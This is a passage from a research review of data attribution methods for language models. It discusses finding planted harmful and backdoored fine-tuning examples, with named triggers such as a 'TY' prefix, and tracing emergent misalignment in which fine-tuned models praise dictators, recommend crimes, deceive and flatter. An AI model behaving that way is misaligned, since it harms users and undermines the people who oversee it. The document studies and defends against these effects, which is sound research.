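Gradient-free scores don't simply approximate gradient-based ones. Three of the methods use a trait direction: Concept Influence, which also uses gradients, and two that don't. On four datasets that cause emergent misalignment, these three nearly always agreed with each other more than the two gradient-free methods agreed with ordinary influence functions. Concept Influence's correlation with ordinary influence functions was between 0.37 and 0.45 on three of the datasets and lower on the medical one. The choice of query therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the method uses gradients. In retraining tests, Concept Influence did best, while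 the vector filter sometimes failed completely on a dataset of wrong answers to math problems.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, found a similar divide among methods that score examples against individual queries. They fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets each and compared twelve methods, which used gradients, the model's own activations, separate embedding models or word overlap. They tested how well one method's scores predicted which of two random training documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Between gradient methods and activation methods it was at most 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

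Even that figure overstates how well one method predicts another. The test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so a method that ranks every document in reverse order counts as a perfect predictor. Schoenegger and Roth advise against using a method from one family as a low-compute first filter for a method from another. They did no retraining, so their results don't show which family is more accurate.

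They also read some of the nearest neighbors by hand. Gradient, activation and embedding methods often placed refusals of unsafe requests next to statements of a model's knowledge cutoff date, although the two share no topic. Both are stock responses that have little to do with solving a task. This is decent evidence that similar activations can reflect a shared behavior as well as a shared topic.

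### Do influence functions fail on language models?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for activations over gradients in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They compared RepSim with a plain dot product of gradients and with two approximations to influence functions, LiSSA and DataInf. In one test, they fine-tuned two chat models on 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones, gave the models new harmful requests, and checked which training examples each method ranked highest. Random ranking would score 8% in every column of the table.

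| Method | Llama-2-7B: top example is harmful | Llama-2-7B: harmful share of top 20 | Mistral-7B: top example is harmful | Mistral-7B: harmful share of top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.1% | 13.4% | 21.2% | 10.7% |
| LiSSA | 0.3% | 14.3% | 21.2% | 10.8% |
| DataInf | 7.3% | 13.6% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| RepSim | 97.7% | 51.3% | 96.0% | 16.1% |

RepSim almost always ranked a harmful example first. But on Mistral, only about three of its top 20 examples were harmful, so someone who used it to clean the dataset would have missed most of the harmful ones.

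Li and colleagues give three reasons for the poor results of influence functions. The first is approximation error. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and they argue that the Hessian then has low rank, meaning that the loss curves in only a few directions. The damped inverse (H + λI)⁻¹ would then be close to I/λ, and the curvature correction would do almost nothing. This fits their results, where LiSSA and the plain dot product were nearly identical. But the approximation is good only if the curvature is small compared with λ in every direction that the gradients use, and low rank doesn't guarantee that. If λ is 0.1, for example, a direction with a curvature of 10 gets a multiplier of about 0.1 in the damped inverse, compared with 10 in I/λ.

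Their second reason is that the formula assumes fine-tuning has converged, and it may not have. During fine-tuning, the accuracy of the gradient methods was low and unstable, while RepSim's stayed high.

The third reason, which they consider the most fundamental, is that changes in parameters don't track changes in behavior. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved the parameters of Llama-2 by the same distance, 0.13, but the success rate of harmful requests rose by 0.24 percentage points in one case and 90.71 in the other. This argument is weak because an influence function multiplies the parameters' movement by the gradient of the query, so two movements of equal length can give very different results.

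Differences in gradient length may explain part of the failure. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, report that examples with short answers have longer gradients, so a raw dot product can favor them whatever they contain. In a similar test with harmful data on Llama-2, normalization raised the share of harmful examples in the top ten of TracIn, the dot-product method, from 3.5% to 63.5%. LESS, a gradient method that uses cosine similarity and corrects for the optimizer, reached 90.4%. The earlier comparison showed that some gradient methods work badly, but it tested weak ones.

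### Labels are not causes

Most of these tests count a method as correct if its top examples share a label with the query. Li and colleagues assume that examples with the same label as the query are the most influential. This assumption is reasonable for harmful examples as a group, since Llama-2 complied with 90.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the mixed dataset and 0.48% after fine-tuning on only the harmless examples. But the harmful examples also differ from the harmless ones in subject and authorship, and RepSim may have responded to those differences.

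The same doubt applies to their backdoor test. With five different trigger phrases in the training data, RepSim's top example had the same trigger as the query at least 95% of the time, while no gradient method exceeded 43%. The subject of the requests can't explain this, because the harmful requests also appeared without a trigger and with a refusal. But several of the triggers had their own stock reply, such as "Sure daddy!" at the start of answers to prompts that ended in "I am your daddy", so a search for repeated phrases might have done as well.

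Li and colleagues also pooled each method's highest-ranked examples and fine-tuned new models on them. For recognizing emotions and transforming sentences, RepSim's selections produced better models than the gradient methods' selections did. For arithmetic, all the selections did about equally well. So RepSim's top examples are good at teaching a task, but this doesn't prove that they caused the original model's answers, since many different subsets of a dataset may be enough to teach the same task.

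### Word overlap and invented facts

If a method only has to find examples that resemble the query, a search engine may be hard to beat. BM25, a standard search formula from the 1990s, scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives more weight to rare words. Sindlinger and colleagues recount that in 2022, Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on facts it hadn't learned, then tried to find the documents that stated them. BM25 did better than TracIn and embedding similarity. It also outperformed TrackStar, a later influence method, at finding passages that support a fact.

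Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, ran a more controlled version of this test. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the constant output of a made-up function, so the model could have learned each fact only from the documents that taught it. They varied the number of documents per fact and sometimes added distractors, documents phrased like the query but about an irrelevant function. They measured recall, the share of a fact's N documents that a method placed in its top N.

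RepSim had low recall in every setting, and BM25 did well throughout. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC influence functions and from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, which uses projected gradients.

This is almost the reverse of what Li and colleagues found for RepSim, probably because the tests involve different properties. The last activation depends heavily on whether a text is a harmful answer or a sentence transformation. It probably depends much less on which of fifty made-up functions the text describes, so other features determine the neighbors.

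Yu and colleagues also traced the failure of the gradient methods to a cause that they could fix. If the model gives a token probability p, then

$$\nabla L_{cross\text{-}entropy}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{log\text{-}odds}$$

where the log-odds loss is −ln(p/(1 − p)). By the end of fine-tuning, the model predicts the planted facts confidently. At p = 0.99, the usual gradient is only 1% as long as the log-odds gradient, so the tokens that taught the fact contribute almost nothing to the document's score, and the rest of the text drowns them out. In one setting with distractors, a dot product of gradients had a recall of 0.01. Switching to log-odds gradients raised it to 0.35, and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document as well raised it to 1.00. The gradients contained the information, and the standard way of adding them up had buried it.

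Because the facts were invented, finding the documents that state them comes close to finding the cause. Yu and colleagues also tested causation directly on an existing fact-tracing benchmark by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining. When they removed the most documents, factual accuracy fell by 40% for TRAK with log-odds gradients, compared with 8% without them. For EK-FAC, it fell by 46% with both changes, compared with 30% without them.

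### Adding a gradient to the activation

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* proposes a compromise called representation gradient tracing (RepT). It describes each example by two vectors from a single layer, joined end to end. The first is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarizes the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the answer, which indicates how that activation should change to produce the answer. The score is the cosine similarity between two examples' joined vectors. RepT uses the layer where activations change most from one layer to the next, or the last layer if no change stands out.

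If a and g are the two parts, the dot product between two examples is

$$h\cdot h'=a\cdot a'+g\cdot g'$$

Comparing parameter gradients multiplies two such similarities, but RepT adds them. If two examples had identical activations and opposite gradients, like the medical question with two answers, RepSim would score the pair 1 and the gradient cosine would be −1. If the two parts also had equal length, RepT would score the pair 0, so the two would no longer be close neighbors. In the paper's ablation, the combination worked better than either part alone.

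RepT recovered planted examples almost perfectly. When 250 of 5,000 examples were harmful, 96.6–99.2% of the 250 examples RepT ranked highest were harmful across three chat models, compared with 24–29% for LESS. When a trigger at the start of the prompt changed the sentiment of the answer, at least 99.7% of RepT's top 250 contained the trigger, while most of the gradient methods did about as well as random ranking. RepT was also faster, taking 0.37 hours on Llama-2-7B compared with 20 hours for an influence function.

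*Where Did It Go Wrong?* includes some causal evidence. Models fine-tuned without the planted examples showed the unwanted behavior in 0–11% of tests, compared with 78–100% for models fine-tuned with them. The planted examples therefore caused the behavior as a group. But RepT was scored only on whether it picked out members of that group, so the scores don't show which of the 250 examples mattered most, or whether some of the harmless ones contributed. The main experiments also did not include retraining without RepT's top examples. The planted examples were also easy to describe in words. All the backdoored prompts began with the letters "TY", so a text search would have found every one.

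### Training the embedding to predict influence

Sun and colleagues address the causal assumption directly with AirRep, which trains an embedding until closeness predicts the results of retraining.

1. Draw 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples each from a large dataset, and fine-tune a small language model on each subset.
2. Measure each model's loss on a set of held-out examples.
3. Train a text encoder so that, for each held-out example, the subsets that produced a lower loss get a higher score. The score is the dot product between the example's embedding and a weighted average of the subset's embeddings. The weights favor the members with the largest dot products with the example, positive or negative.

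The encoder starts as GTE-Small, an ordinary embedding model with 30 million parameters. Sun and colleagues tested the trained encoder on data outside its training set, using the LDS, which compares predicted losses with the results of retraining. AirRep's LDS averaged 0.26 over four datasets. The best gradient method, LoGra, which is an influence function on compressed gradients, averaged 0.18. GTE-Small without the extra training scored 0.08, and the language model's own final-layer activations scored 0.04.

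That last number is the most direct causal test of RepSim's approach, and it is very low. The score for final-layer activations was below 0.02 on three of the datasets and reached 0.12 only on SafeRLHF, which contains safe and unsafe answers. The test is demanding, because random subsets contain nearly the same mix of subjects and differ mainly in details. Activations could fail it and still identify a whole group of harmful examples. But they evidently provide little information about which individual examples lower the loss on a query.

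Sun and colleagues also ran a label test on the same data, checking whether the top-ranked training example came from the same source as the query or had the same safety label. The two tests gave conflicting results. Tulu in the table is a mixture of twelve instruction datasets.

| Method | Same source, Tulu | LDS, Tulu | Same safety label, SafeRLHF | LDS, SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra, 1,152 coordinates | 76.6% | 0.10 | 78.0% | 0.25 |
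| LoGra, 18,432 coordinates | 86.0% | 0.15 | 83.2% | 0.27 |
| GTE-Small | 76.6% | 0.01 | 90.6% | 0.27 |
| AirRep | 88.2% | 0.15 | 87.2% | 0.46 |

On Tulu, GTE-Small and the smaller version of LoGra found the right source equally often, but only LoGra's scores predicted the results of retraining well. On SafeRLHF, GTE-Small matched safety labels best, but AirRep predicted the results of retraining far better. A method's success at recovering labels is therefore a poor guide to how well it measures influence.

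*STRIDE* (2026) also starts from subsets of the training data, but models their causal effect as shifts in activation space. Because training causes these shifts, they are direct evidence of the data's effect. In language model pretraining, *STRIDE* reached a higher LDS than earlier methods.

AirRep shows that closeness can stand in for influence in a space built for that purpose. But its vectors come from a separate encoder, so its success is little evidence about the geometry inside the model under study. An encoder trained with a 0.5-billion-parameter model also worked for models of up to 7 billion parameters, and once trained it processes examples nearly a hundred times faster than gradient methods. But the encoder learns only from the kinds of data in its training subsets. Sun and colleagues suggest that AirRep fell behind GTE-Small on safety labels because the conversations used to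 train it contained nothing harmful. Someone looking for a hidden property can't be sure that the encoder's training data included it.

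## Can distances predict what a dataset will teach before training?

Data attribution starts from a behavior that a trained model already has, but a company about to fine-tune a chatbot would rather know in advance whether a dataset will make the chatbot worse, and on which questions. Two recent methods try to forecast this from the model's activations before fine-tuning. One measures how far the training answers lie along a trait direction, and the other measures how close a new question is to the training questions. Emergent misalignment is a hard test for both, because it is difficult to tell from reading the data how broad its effects will be.

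### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), Betley was fine-tuning a model on insecure code for another experiment when he asked it about its alignment, and it claimed to be misaligned. In the study that followed in 2025, the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of code with security vulnerabilities. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Models fine-tuned on secure code did neither.

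Another control kept the vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that this largely removed the broad misalignment. The code was almost the same in both datasets, so the hidden property can't be in the code alone. It seems closer to bad intent, which depends on the request and the answer together. But Nadaf didn't find this contrast in Qwen2.5-14B, where 1.8–5.2% of answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on the insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after fine-tuning on the educational version.

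The rate also depends on how researchers measure it. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) scored eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, in eight models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. Models with similar overall rates often differed in which behaviors had increased, so predicting a single misalignment score would miss much of what a dataset will teach.

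### Persona Vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, turned the name of a trait into a direction in activation space. The article *Toward Steering LLM Personality* and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure:

1. A language model writes pairs of opposing instructions, such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI", along with 40 neutral questions.
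2. The model under study answers each question ten times under each instruction.
3. A judge model scores the answers, and the researchers keep those that are coherent and follow the instruction.
4. They average the activations at one layer over the tokens of each answer, then over all the answers of each kind, and subtract:

$$v=\bar h_{trait}-\bar h_{opposite}$$

Anything that both groups of answers have in common, such as their language, mostly cancels in the subtraction.

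Chen and colleagues forecast a dataset's effect by computing its projection difference, which is how much further the training answers lie along v than the model's own answers to the same questions. They tested three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate) on eight fine-tuning datasets, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning increased a trait more when the dataset had a higher projection difference. Kowal and colleagues later used the same measure to rank individual examples within harmful datasets.

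This forecast requires no fine-tuning, but someone has to name the trait first. It also assumes that the trait's direction keeps its meaning as the model changes, which has some support. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted trait directions from the language model OLMo-3-7B after only 0.22% of its pretraining. Adding those directions to the activations of the finished chat model still made it express the traits. But *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness changes when a prompt gives the model a different persona. A direction taken from the ordinary assistant may therefore become less accurate as fine-tuning moves the model away from that role.

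### Distance from the training questions

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) tried to predict which questions a harmful dataset would affect most. The four datasets contained insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless extreme sports advice. The study tested 12 combinations of these datasets and six models of 14 to 32 billion parameters.

1. They sampled 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real users' requests to chatbots, and kept the 822 to which a small model gave a harmful answer when told to be evil.
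2. Before fine-tuning, they ran the model on the training prompts, took the activation at the last token of each, and averaged these to get a center μ.
3. They measured how far each of the 822 prompts was from the center:

$$d(x)=1-\cos(a(x),\mu)$$

4. They fine-tuned the model, collected its answer to each prompt, and had GPT-5.4 rate the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100.
5. They sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into equal bins of at most 20, and computed the rank correlation between distance and average harmfulness across the bins.

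The correlation was strongly negative in all 12 combinations and averaged −0.73, so the fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data. Before fine-tuning, the average for the same models was −0.07, so they hadn't already been giving more harmful answers to those prompts. The filter in the first step didn't create the pattern either, since the four models trained on insecure code had an average correlation of −0.75 on all 2,000 prompts.

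*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) provides independent evidence for a mechanism. The paper measures how much of each test prompt's activation lay within the 128 main directions of the training prompts' activations. During fine-tuning, the activations of prompts with more overlap shifted more like those of the training prompts. At a middle layer, overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, it accounted for only 26%. These figures concern shifts in activations, not harmfulness, and come only from Qwen models.

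### How much does the distance predict?

Averaging over bins makes the relationship look much tighter than it is for single prompts. Suppose that harmfulness depends linearly on distance, plus independent noise, and that the correlation across single prompts is r. The correlation across averages of n prompts is then about

$$r_n=\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+(1-r^2)/n}}$$

Li and colleagues report an average linear correlation of −0.72 across bins. With 20 prompts per bin, that corresponds to an r of about −0.22 for single answers, so distance accounts for roughly 5% of the variance in their scores. Distance can therefore identify which kinds of question are at risk, but not whether the answer to a particular question will be harmful.

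The activations contain more information than this one distance does. Zhang and colleagues fitted a model that predicted each question's harmfulness score from the activations it produced before fine-tuning, and it explained 20–50% of the variance on held-out questions. Part of their advantage comes from averaging 50 or 100 answers per question, which reduces noise. They also needed scores from the fine-tuned model to fit the prediction, so their method can't forecast what a new dataset will teach before training.

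Li and colleagues' headline figure has a milder form of the same problem. For each combination, they report the layer with the strongest correlation, and nobody can identify that layer before fine-tuning. Many other layers also had negative correlations, so this choice probably exaggerates the effect without creating it. The judge is a smaller concern. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings of 200 answers, but random errors would weaken the relationship with distance. Scoring errors could create that relationship only if the judge were systematically harsher on answers to nearby prompts.

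A more serious alternative explanation is that some prompts leave more room for harm. Advice can go wrong in more ways than a translation can. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how open-ended each prompt was. For the three advice datasets, the more open-ended prompts were much closer to the training data, so distance may partly measure open-endedness in those datasets. Insecure code showed no such relationship, so open-endedness can't explain the result there.

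The low correlation before fine-tuning doesn't settle this, because a model that rarely gives harmful answers will rarely give them even when a prompt leaves more room for them. A better control is a model that is harmful for another reason. Li and colleagues took models without the harmful fine-tuning and told them to be evil, and the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was only −0.08. But they measured distance from the insecure-code data, the one dataset for which open-endedness was not a concern. The same comparison with the advice datasets would be more informative.

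Some of the nearest prompts may also have been medical or programming questions, which the dataset directly teaches the model to answer harmfully. Domingues and colleagues exclude test questions that fall within the training domain because harmful answers to them aren't emergent.

For one model, Gemma-3-27B trained on insecure code, Euclidean distance gave a positive correlation and cosine distance gave a negative one. The prompts' cosines with the center were all between 0.95 and 0.99, while the lengths of their activations varied widely, so Euclidean distance mostly measured length. Longer activations happened to occur with more harmful answers.

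Distance also fails to predict the effect of small changes in wording. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the eight questions from the original study. The meaning stayed largely intact, but average harmfulness varied by 51 to 74 points depending on the tokens. The correlation between harmfulness and distance was between −0.06 and −0.12 for these changes, and between −0.23 and 0.07 for paraphrases. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's harmfulness scores did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75 across both kinds of change, but finding this direction also requires fine-tuning the model first.

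### The same questions with different answers

The distance depends only on the training questions, so it stays the same when the answers change. For twelve of their thirteen datasets, Domingues and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on the same prompts with good answers. These models showed almost no increase in misalignment, even though every test question was exactly as far from the good dataset as from the bad one. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from a public forum, pairing each question with either its most upvoted or its most downvoted answer. Both versions caused some broad misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more.

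Distance can therefore suggest where a lesson will spread, but not whether the lesson is harmful. Projection difference can suggest whether it is harmful because it depends on the answers, but it leaves out how strongly the lesson carries over to a particular question. Distance roughly measures that carry-over, so combining the two would probably give a better forecast.

Nadaf's gradient-based forecast has the same limitation as distance. For each test question, Nadaf calculated how much the first training step would raise the probability of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one. The results correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual change during fine-tuning. But the forecast worked for both the educational and the insecure code, and by this measure a first step on ordinary chat data favored misaligned answers more than a first step on insecure code did. The calculation identified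 the questions on which the model's preferences would change most, but it would have been a poor way to choose a safe dataset.

The outcome also depends on the model and the length of training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the performance on the intended task. Distance and projection difference depend only on the dataset and the starting model, so neither can show when during training the misalignment will begin.

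### The same content in a different format

The advice datasets share a format as well as bad advice. In all of them, a user asks a question in ordinary prose and the assistant replies in prose, as in most of the test questions. To separate format from content, Li and colleagues rewrote three datasets. They turned the bad medical advice into code, so that a question about eligibility to donate blood became a request for a function that checks eligibility. They did the same with a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, in which the assistant says, for example, that it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. They also turned the insecure code into conversations that gave insecure programming advice.

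The code versions caused less misalignment than the prose versions for every model and dataset tested, by an average of 52.5%. This fits the distance result, since the prose versions resemble the test questions more closely. Two datasets with the same hidden property can therefore differ by a factor of two in how much broad harm they cause.

However, the rewriting changed some of the content. In one insecure-code example, the original answer contains a faulty pattern for checking web addresses. In the prose version, the assistant also tells the user that the fault is fine and that fixing it would be "unnecessary fussiness". This advice is more explicitly bad, so it might cause more misalignment in any format. The medical and aesthetic examples changed less in the rewriting, so they are better evidence that format itself matters.

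### Is there one direction for misalignment?

If different harmful datasets all move a model along the same direction, a single trait direction could be used to screen any of them. Soligo and colleagues (2025) argued in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* that such a direction exists. They fine-tuned models on different datasets, extracted a misalignment direction from each model's activations, and found that the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8.

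Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with datasets in different formats. The table gives the average cosine across layers for Qwen2.5-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B.

| Model | Directions compared | Shared by the datasets | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Medical and aesthetic | Format | 0.80 |
| Olmo | Medical and financial | Format | 0.77 |
| Qwen | Medical and medical as code | Content | 0.46 |
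| Olmo | Financial and insecure code | Neither | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical and insecure code | Neither | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical and aesthetic as code | Neither | −0.12 |

Two datasets in the same format, one of bad medical advice and one of odd tastes in music, had more similar directions than two datasets with the same bad medical advice in different formats. Content still mattered, because the directions of the two medical datasets were much more similar than those of datasets that shared neither content nor format.

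Li and colleagues also tested whether removing the misalignment direction found with one dataset would reduce the misalignment caused by another. Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction from its activations lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%. This is stronger evidence against a universal direction than the cosines are, because directions with low cosine similarity can still have similar effects. For example, the earliest trait directions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones. But the removal test covers only one pair of datasets in one model.

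Evidence for a shared mechanism comes mostly from datasets in one format. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on the medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked each model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how much they contributed to the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Restoring the top five to their state before fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. Nadaf found that the same three kinds of advice shifted a larger Qwen model's activations in very similar directions (a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes to the model). Neither comparison included a model trained on code, so both results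 are compatible with Li and colleagues' table.

Nadaf studied the model before fine-tuning, using four subject areas that included code. Nadaf told the model that a speaker was either reckless or careful, had it read the same answers in both cases, and recorded how its activations differed. The main directions of difference had an overlap of 0.51 across subject areas, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions. Blocking these directions throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had almost no effect. However, the model also stopped learning the narrow harmful behavior, so the intervention may have prevented it from representing a bad adviser at all.

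These findings are compatible if a model has a shared representation of a reckless speaker but fine-tuning on code also changes other things. Zhang and colleagues note that models trained on insecure code give more code-like answers to unrelated questions. A direction extracted from such a model may therefore partly separate code from prose, which would lower its cosine similarity with the advice directions even if both models had become reckless.

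Li and colleagues also reject the idea that emergent misalignment is the adoption of an evil persona, because telling a model to be evil didn't reproduce the relationship with distance. The correlation under the evil prompt averaged −0.08, but it varied widely between models. In Olmo it was −0.66, close to the −0.65 found after fine-tuning, while in Gemma it was 0.69. The distance result rules out an evil persona that appears equally on every question, but a fine-tuned model might still adopt one more readily when a question resembles its training data.

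The high similarity among advice datasets is weak evidence that a direction tracks harmful intent in general, because those datasets also share a format. A direction taken from a model trained on bad advice could miss insecure code entirely. It would be safer to extract the direction from the starting model, using contrasting answers in the same format as the data to be screened.

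## Can attribution pick out the harmful examples that matter most?

Researchers can test attribution on a finished model by removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining. Emergent misalignment suits this test well. Researchers know what behavior to look for, because they caused it on purpose. They also know which data caused it, since fine-tuning on good answers to the same questions causes almost no misalignment. Fine-tuning on a few thousand short conversations also takes little enough compute to repeat many times. A method that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on ordinary training data.

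### Removing a fifth of the bad advice

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested whether some harmful examples cause more misalignment than others. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice for about 370 training steps, and did the same with bad advice about cars and about education. They asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another language model rated ten answers to each question from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9 (totally aligned), and the researchers counted answers rated below 3 as misaligned.

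The same ratings supplied the query. Let m be how misaligned the judge found an answer, which is 9 minus its rating, and let m̄ be the average over the ten answers to that question. The gradient of the query is then, in essence,

$$\nabla\phi=\sum_{x}\sum_{j=1}^{10}(m_{xj}-\bar m_x)\,\nabla\log p(y_{xj}\mid x)$$

where y_xj is the j-th answer to question x. If nine answers have an m of 0 and one has an m of 9, the bad answer gets a weight of 8.1 and each good one gets −0.9. The weights for each question add up to zero, so whatever all ten answers share mostly cancels, as it does in the calculation of a trait direction.

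Paulo and colleagues scored every training example against this query with EK-FAC, removed a fifth of the data and retrained. They ran each condition 12 times, using four sets of starting parameters and three orderings of the data. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a text classifier that rates how harmful a request or answer is without using the fine-tuned model. The table gives the results for career advice.

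| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20%, by WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful 20%, by WildGuard | About 47% |

Each removal took out 1,180 examples of bad advice, but the misalignment rate differed by almost 15 percentage points depending on which examples were removed. The bad examples don't all contribute equally to misalignment. Influence scores also produced a larger gap than WildGuard on the other two datasets, and gradient cosine similarity did nearly as well as EK-FAC. Ranking examples by length or training loss had little or no effect.

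Two simpler explanations don't fit the results. Removing data shortens training, but the gap stayed about the same when the researchers repeated some remaining examples to make up for the missing steps. The query also used the questions from the final evaluation, which might have given it an unfair advantage, but a query built from half the questions worked about as well on the full set.

Removing the most influential fifth, though, cut misalignment by only a ninth. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) similarly reports that using standard influence scores to remove up to 10% of a small language model's training data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. The paper concludes that the standard method is ineffective for this purpose.

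Some of the misalignment behind the 45% figure may also not be emergent by the definition that Domingues and colleagues use. Many of the 44 questions ask for practical advice, such as whether to go scuba diving without training, and the models did worst on these. A model that had only learned to give bad advice on every subject would therefore have a high misalignment rate. However, scores based only on questions about the model's persona and worldview also predicted misalignment on the advice questions, and vice versa, so the two kinds of misalignment seem to come from many of the same examples.

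### Training on a few hundred examples

Removal has a small effect partly because bad examples can replace one another. A random 5% of the career dataset (295 examples) made the model slightly more misaligned than all 5,900 did. Removing any 1,180 examples therefore leaves more than enough to produce the behavior.

Training only on selected examples reveals larger differences. The misalignment rate ranged from 20% to 60% depending on which 5% of the examples Paulo and colleagues chose. They also sorted the dataset by influence, divided it into ten equal groups and trained a separate model on each. The misalignment rate was about 20 points higher for the most influential tenth than for a random tenth, and about 20 points lower for the least influential tenth. The rate generally rose with influence across the whole range, so the scores can distinguish between typical examples as well as extreme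 ones. WildGuard's ranking also produced a rising trend, though usually a weaker one.

The most influential examples are blatantly wrong. One tells a mobile developer interested in scientific research to wait for an invitation to join NASA as a lead scientist. Some of the least influential examples are barely wrong. One advises a business analyst who wants to move into sales to read about negotiation and practice pitches with friends. So the scores probably measure, in part, how bad the advice is. Models trained on the least influential fifth also learned the narrow task less well, giving bad advice in the training domain slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset.

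To find out what else mattered, Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlations were only moderate. Selecting training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence did, so influence scores can identify which examples matter, but they don't explain why those examples matter.

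### Recognizing bad advice and measuring its effect

WildGuard may have done poorly on these datasets because every example was bad advice, so there was nothing to separate. Paulo and colleagues therefore made a mixture that was half good advice and half bad. WildGuard distinguished the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet removing data by EK-FAC score changed the model's behavior slightly more than removing it by WildGuard score.

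That advantage appears to be small. The paper's main text describes the two methods as equally effective in one sentence and EK-FAC as better in another. According to its appendix, removing the top fifth of examples by EK-FAC score led to "slightly smaller misalignment rates", even though 4% of the examples EK-FAC selected were good advice and none of WildGuard's were. In a mixture of 1,000 examples, WildGuard would remove 200 pieces of bad advice and leave 300. EK-FAC would remove 192, along with 8 pieces of good advice, and leave 308. The model trained on slightly more bad advice ended up slightly less misaligned, so if the difference is real, the bad advice EK-FAC removed contributed more to misalignment.

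This is possible because AUROC treats all bad examples as equally important. Suppose that a dataset has five good examples, which have no effect on misalignment, and five bad ones, which raise it by 10, 6, 2, 1 and 1 points. Suppose also that these effects simply add up. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, but it has no reason to rank one bad example above another, so removing its top two lowers misalignment by 8 points on average. Now consider an attribution method that produces this ranking, from highest to lowest:

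| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The attribution method has an AUROC of only 0.68, but removing the two examples it ranks highest lowers misalignment by 16 points. Removing its top five lowers misalignment by 18 points, while removing the classifier's top five eliminates all 20 points.

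Attribution is therefore most useful when we can remove only some of the harmful data, or when a classifier can't recognize it. Neither condition would have held for someone cleaning the half-good mixture, because removing the half that WildGuard ranked most harmful would have eliminated nearly all the bad advice. The experiment removed only a fifth of the data.

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast when unsafe examples were rare. They mixed fewer than 100 unsafe conversations into 10,000 harmless ones and scored how well each method found them, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking scores below 0.01. WildGuard averaged 0.827 over three such datasets. LESS, a gradient method, averaged between 0.63 and 0.70, depending on the model. But they report that removing only the 30 examples LESS ranked highest and retraining improved safety more than doing the same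 with strong baseline methods.

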